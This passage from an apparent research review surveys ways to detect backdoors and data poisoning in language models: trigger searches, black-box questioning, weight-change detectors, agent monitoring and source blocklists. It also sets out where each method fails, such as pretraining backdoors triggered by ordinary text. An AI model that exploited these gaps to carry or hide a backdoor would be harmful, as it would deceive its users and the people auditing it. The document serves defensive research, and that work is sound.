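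Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *ToxScreen*, building about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Three methods that used the model's gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one. Instead, they found other strings that made the model misbehave, as ordinary jailbreaks do.

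A simpler method inserted each of about 24,000 candidate strings into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often they caused the behaviour being tested for. It identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list and inserted each candidate at the position used in training. A real defender would have to guess both the trigger and its position. Testing 24,000 single tokens takes 3.6 million prompts, and testing every ordered pair would take about 86 billion. No method found every backdoor, though Hughes and colleagues noticed that some poisoned models were unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which could at least prompt a closer look.

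*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that a defender who does not know the attacker's aim cannot find a well-made backdoor. Models contain many harmless rules that look like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", so an open-ended search would raise a lot of false alarms. In Microsoft's tests, the scanner found most backdoors with a fixed response without knowing the planted behaviour, so the paper's claim is too strong for that type. The argument is more convincing for a backdoor that inserts a different security flaw into each program.

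Auditors who cannot see a model's weights can still look for backdoors by questioning it. One method feeds the model's answers back to it as new prompts and checks whether a trigger appears. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), this worked best on Qwen-3, where triggers appeared in 10 of 142 rounds (7.0%). On Llama-3.2 it found one trigger in 190 rounds, while a clean Llama model produced two false positives in 193, one of them because the model had mentioned surveillance cameras. Draganov and colleagues had similar trouble when they questioned models directly. Their questions raised suspicion in every evaluation of models with the plain form of their poison, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model, and they worked much less well on a backdoored version.

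Someone who has a model's weights can look for unusual changes in them. A detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoored model in its tests, but also two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. A false-alarm rate measured on one training method may therefore not hold for another.

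This detector examines what fine-tuning changed, so it would probably miss a backdoor already present in the base model. ToxScreen's backdoors also came from fine-tuning, usually on data that was 10% poison. Hu and colleagues created backdoors during pretraining with data that was at most 0.1% poison, and the strongest used ordinary text as the trigger. Good results on fine-tuned models are therefore weak evidence that scanners would find these pretraining backdoors.

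Hu and colleagues think monitoring an agent's actions is more practical. A monitor that blocks unapproved downloads could stop the attacker's command whatever caused it. Matsuoka adds that scanning the weights cannot find a harmful rule planted later in an agent's stored memory or in a plug-in. Limiting the agent's permissions would reduce the damage in those cases too, for example by preventing a tricked agent from deleting backups.

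### Blocking and ranking sources

Chatbot operators can block retrieval from listed domains or rank trusted sources above doubtful ones. None of the chatbot audits described earlier compared answers to the same questions before and after such a change, but the audit by Alyukov and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the effect of blocking. Only 4 of the 21 false answers in that audit cited a Pravda site. If the chatbots listed their sources fully, blocking the whole Pravda network would have prevented at most about a fifth of the false answers. It would also have removed the network's pages from 30 answers that cited them without confirming their claims.

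Even this may be too optimistic, because a chatbot could have found the same claim on a site missing from the blocklist. Ranking helps when a search returns both a news report and a fabrication, but in a data void there may be no better page to put first. An operator could have the chatbot decline to answer unless it finds a trusted source, but this would also prevent it from answering honest questions about obscure subjects.

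A blocklist also requires someone to decide which sources to trust. The NSA guidance calls such judgements about domains "ad-hoc and insufficient" for web-crawled training data, and operators who rank search results have the same problem. They could measure a blocklist's benefit by asking the same questions on the same day with it switched on and off.

### Who can afford which defence

Any developer can afford to hash its training data, but having a language model read all of it is expensive. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, reading Olmo 3's pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens would cost about $590,000, roughly a fifth of the developers' estimate for the whole training run. A frontier laboratory could easily afford that, although Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will make companies invest enough in auditing data and models. An open-data project might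 have to check only a sample, which would probably miss a few hundred poisoned documents.

Open projects publish their filters, which helps attackers, but outsiders can also inspect the data for poison. Microsoft's scanner needs no extra training, and anyone can run it on a model with public weights, but customers of a closed model have to rely on the developer. Fuller audits are expensive, and Hershkovitz considers methods for removing a learned behaviour without retraining both costly and immature.

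For developers working in languages with little text, losing usable text is often a bigger problem than the cost of filtering. At the same assumed price, a model could screen 10 billion tokens for $1,000. But if it wrongly removed 7.8% of them, the rate at which one judge flagged clean examples in the Phantom Transfer tests, the developer would lose 780 million tokens that might be hard to replace. The judge might also be less accurate in such a language. Blocking state-influenced outlets could remove even more text, since they supply nearly a fifth of the Uyghur pages that Li and colleagues studied.

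These developers also face a greater risk. Graf and colleagues expect that attackers could more easily fill a large share of the web in a small language. The NSA guidance advises organisations that cannot vet web-crawled data to avoid it until better ways of establishing trust exist. A developer with plenty of licensed books and news could follow that advice, but developers working in many small languages would have to give up much of the available text.
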